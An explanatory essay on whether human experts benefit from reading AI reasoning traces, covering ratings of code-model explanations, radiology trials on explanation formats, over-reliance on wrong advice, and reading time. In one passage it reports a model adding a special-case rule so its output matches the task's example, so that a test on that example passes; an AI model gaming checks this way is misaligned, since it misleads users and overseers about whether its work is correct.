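Programmers can check a trace by running the program, which is more informative than comparing it with an answer key. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, 21 graduate students with backgrounds in computer science rated how six models had approached 100 programming tasks. The researchers considered the raw traces too long and hard to interpret, so they had every model, even R1, write its reasoning as numbered steps. This produced 600 explanations of about six steps each.

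The students marked which of the task's requirements each explanation covered, whether each step followed from the ones before it, and whether it helped to solve the problem. The last column shows how many of the programs passed their tests on the 86 easier tasks.

| Model | Requirements covered | Steps that followed logically | Useful steps | Programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 99.4% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 41.9% |
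| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.9% | 96.5% | 94.8% | 37.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 29.1% |
| QwQ | 90.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.0% | 84.2% | 79.6% | 27.9% |

By these ratings, R1 covered almost every requirement, but only 37% of its programs worked. QwQ was rated lower than R1 in all three categories, but a slightly higher share of its programs worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash was rated lowest, partly because its explanations often broke off mid-sentence.

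Within the sample, programs with more complete explanations worked slightly more often. The rank correlation between completeness and failure was −0.10 on the easier tasks and −0.22 on the 14 hard ones. A correlation of −1 would mean that failures always had the less complete explanations. These correlations are too weak for a programmer to rely on when judging a single program.

One reason may be that a plan can cover every requirement in general terms and still omit a detail the program needs to work. The students found something missing in 44.5% of the explanations, most often how to handle an unusual input. For example, one explanation describes how to calculate the correlation between students' scores and their grades, but not what should happen if a score isn't a number. Because the explanation covers the main steps, an omission like this hardly affects the rating.

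A sound plan can also lead to faulty code. *Are They All Good?* (2025) looked at prompted explanations and found that 18.5% of programs contained errors despite a correct explanation, while 11.9% of correct programs came with a flawed one.

These two figures give a rough estimate of how well a perfect reader could do. If half of all programs worked, someone who accepted every program with a correct explanation would accept about 20% of the faulty ones. If 70% worked, they would accept about 47% of the faulty ones. The estimate assumes that both figures apply to the same set of programs.

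Reading the explanation can still reveal things that tests miss. One task asked for a function that adds a random number to a count. The model's explanation included a special rule for one starting value so that the result would match the example in the task. A programmer who read this would see that the model had fitted its plan to the example, but a test that used the same example would pass.

The high agreement between the students, 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, is for the average of three raters. For a single rater it is about 0.68 to 0.83, which is more relevant to programmers at work because they usually read alone. It is also unclear how the tasks were assigned. The paper states that three students rated each task and that each student rated ten, but 21 students rating ten tasks each would give 210 ratings, not the 300 required.

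### Radiologists who read the reasoning before they decide

Studies that rate a model's reasoning don't show whether reading it changes what experts do, and few experiments test this. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* counted 176 articles on using DeepSeek's models for clinical decisions, and only two reported randomized trials.

The largest relevant experiment used GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. Another saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw its five most likely diagnoses with reasons, and a fourth saw a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

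| | Diagnosis, little or no explanation | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| AI's diagnosis was correct | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

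But the groups also received different diagnoses. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 patients when it explained its steps, and on 15 when it gave little or no explanation. One patient in 20 is 5 percentage points, so that extra correct diagnosis could explain much of the 7.2-point lead. The step-by-step explanations also beat the lists of five by 9.7 points, but GPT-4's first choice in those lists was right on three fewer patients, which could explain the whole difference.

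When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the lead over the group with little or no explanation was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081). This result is uncertain because the paper prints the same numbers for the comparison with radiologists who had no AI. A better test would give every group the same diagnoses and change only the explanation.

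How often the radiologists followed wrong advice is more informative than their overall accuracy. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news article about the experiment, step-by-step explanations led to more appropriate reliance, while the lists of five made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is surprising because a list of alternatives should remind doctors that the first suggestion may be wrong. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against an answer somewhat reduced acceptance of wrong answers. But the radiologists who read step-by-step explanations saw only four wrong diagnoses each, so the result may depend on those four patients.

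### Does expertise protect against a persuasive mistake?

Expertise seems to offer some protection. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a test of this by Lee and colleagues, published in the journal *Radiology*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 patients from chest images, first alone and later with advice from one of two models. The better model, built on GPT-5, was right 76% of the time, and the other, GPT-4o, was right 27% of the time. Both models gave reasons for their diagnoses.

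When the reasons were better written, readers were less likely to reject correct advice (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong advice (1.71). Readers were less likely to accept wrong advice if they had more expertise (0.54) or were more confident in their own diagnosis (0.80).

Suppose, as an invented example, that less expert readers accept 40% of wrong suggestions when the reasons given are poor. With better reasons, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise this to about 53%. If the effects of expertise and better reasons multiply, expert readers would accept about 26% with poor reasons and 38% with better ones. Experts given better reasons would then do about as well as less expert readers given poor ones.

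RT Medical concludes that explanations help readers who can criticize them and harm those who can't. This goes slightly beyond the figures, which describe the effects of expertise and of good writing separately. If the two effects multiply, persuasive reasons mislead experts too, although experts are less likely to be misled to begin with. The study also had only ten readers, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the reasons independently of the case, so some wrong explanations may have been persuasive because the case looked like a different disease.

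Experts probably resist bad advice because they can compare it with their own answer. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists scored 83% on 50 difficult images, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. A radiologist who disagrees with such a model is usually right to, while a trainee has much less reason to be sure. Today's models may do better on these images, which would make it harder for an expert to know when to overrule them.

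The people who most need protection from wrong AI advice may also benefit most from AI assistance. Omnicuris, a medical education service, reports that in a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, AI assistance improved the diagnosis of chest images, particularly among radiologists still in training. So a hospital that gave AI explanations only to its experts would reduce the harm from wrong advice but lose much of the benefit.

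Training in AI does not reliably prevent over-reliance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the ChatGPT suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free suggestions.

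This trial shows that doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses can still be misled. The physicians read ordinary advice from GPT-4o rather than a reasoning trace, and no group worked without AI. None of these experiments tested whether a full trace would have helped the physicians find the planted errors.

### How long does careful reading take?

The students who rated programming explanations took 12 to 15 minutes per task. If each task included explanations from all six models, they spent an average of 2 to 2.5 minutes on each explanation of roughly 300 words.

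Full traces would take much longer. R1's traces in the medical study by Moëll and colleagues averaged about 600 words for right answers and 1,350 for wrong ones, assuming six characters per word. At the students' pace, a doctor would need 4 to 5 minutes to read a typical trace with a right answer and 9 to 11 minutes for one with a wrong answer. The 3,000-word traces in DeltaBench would take 20 to 25 minutes each. These estimates are rough because experts may read faster in their own field, but long traces that often change direction may slow them down.

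Researchers increasingly leave the reading of traces to models, partly because it takes people so long. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) used three models to judge whether 3,376 programming traces were valid, and two people decided only the cases in which the models weren't confident enough. In the final labels, 85% of the traces from a newer version of R1 were marked valid, compared with 60% of those from a much smaller model. Using models as judges makes large studies possible, but most of the labels no longer reflect what an expert would notice. If the models all tend to overlook missing steps, for example, they may all be confident and wrong, and no person will look at the trace.

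Programmers can avoid some of this work by testing the result. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) cuts traces short, has the model write a program from what remains, and runs the program to see whether the missing part was needed. A programmer can likewise run the finished program first and read the trace only if a test fails, when it may help find the mistake. Doctors can't test a treatment this way before deciding, so it matters much more whether reading the trace helps them.
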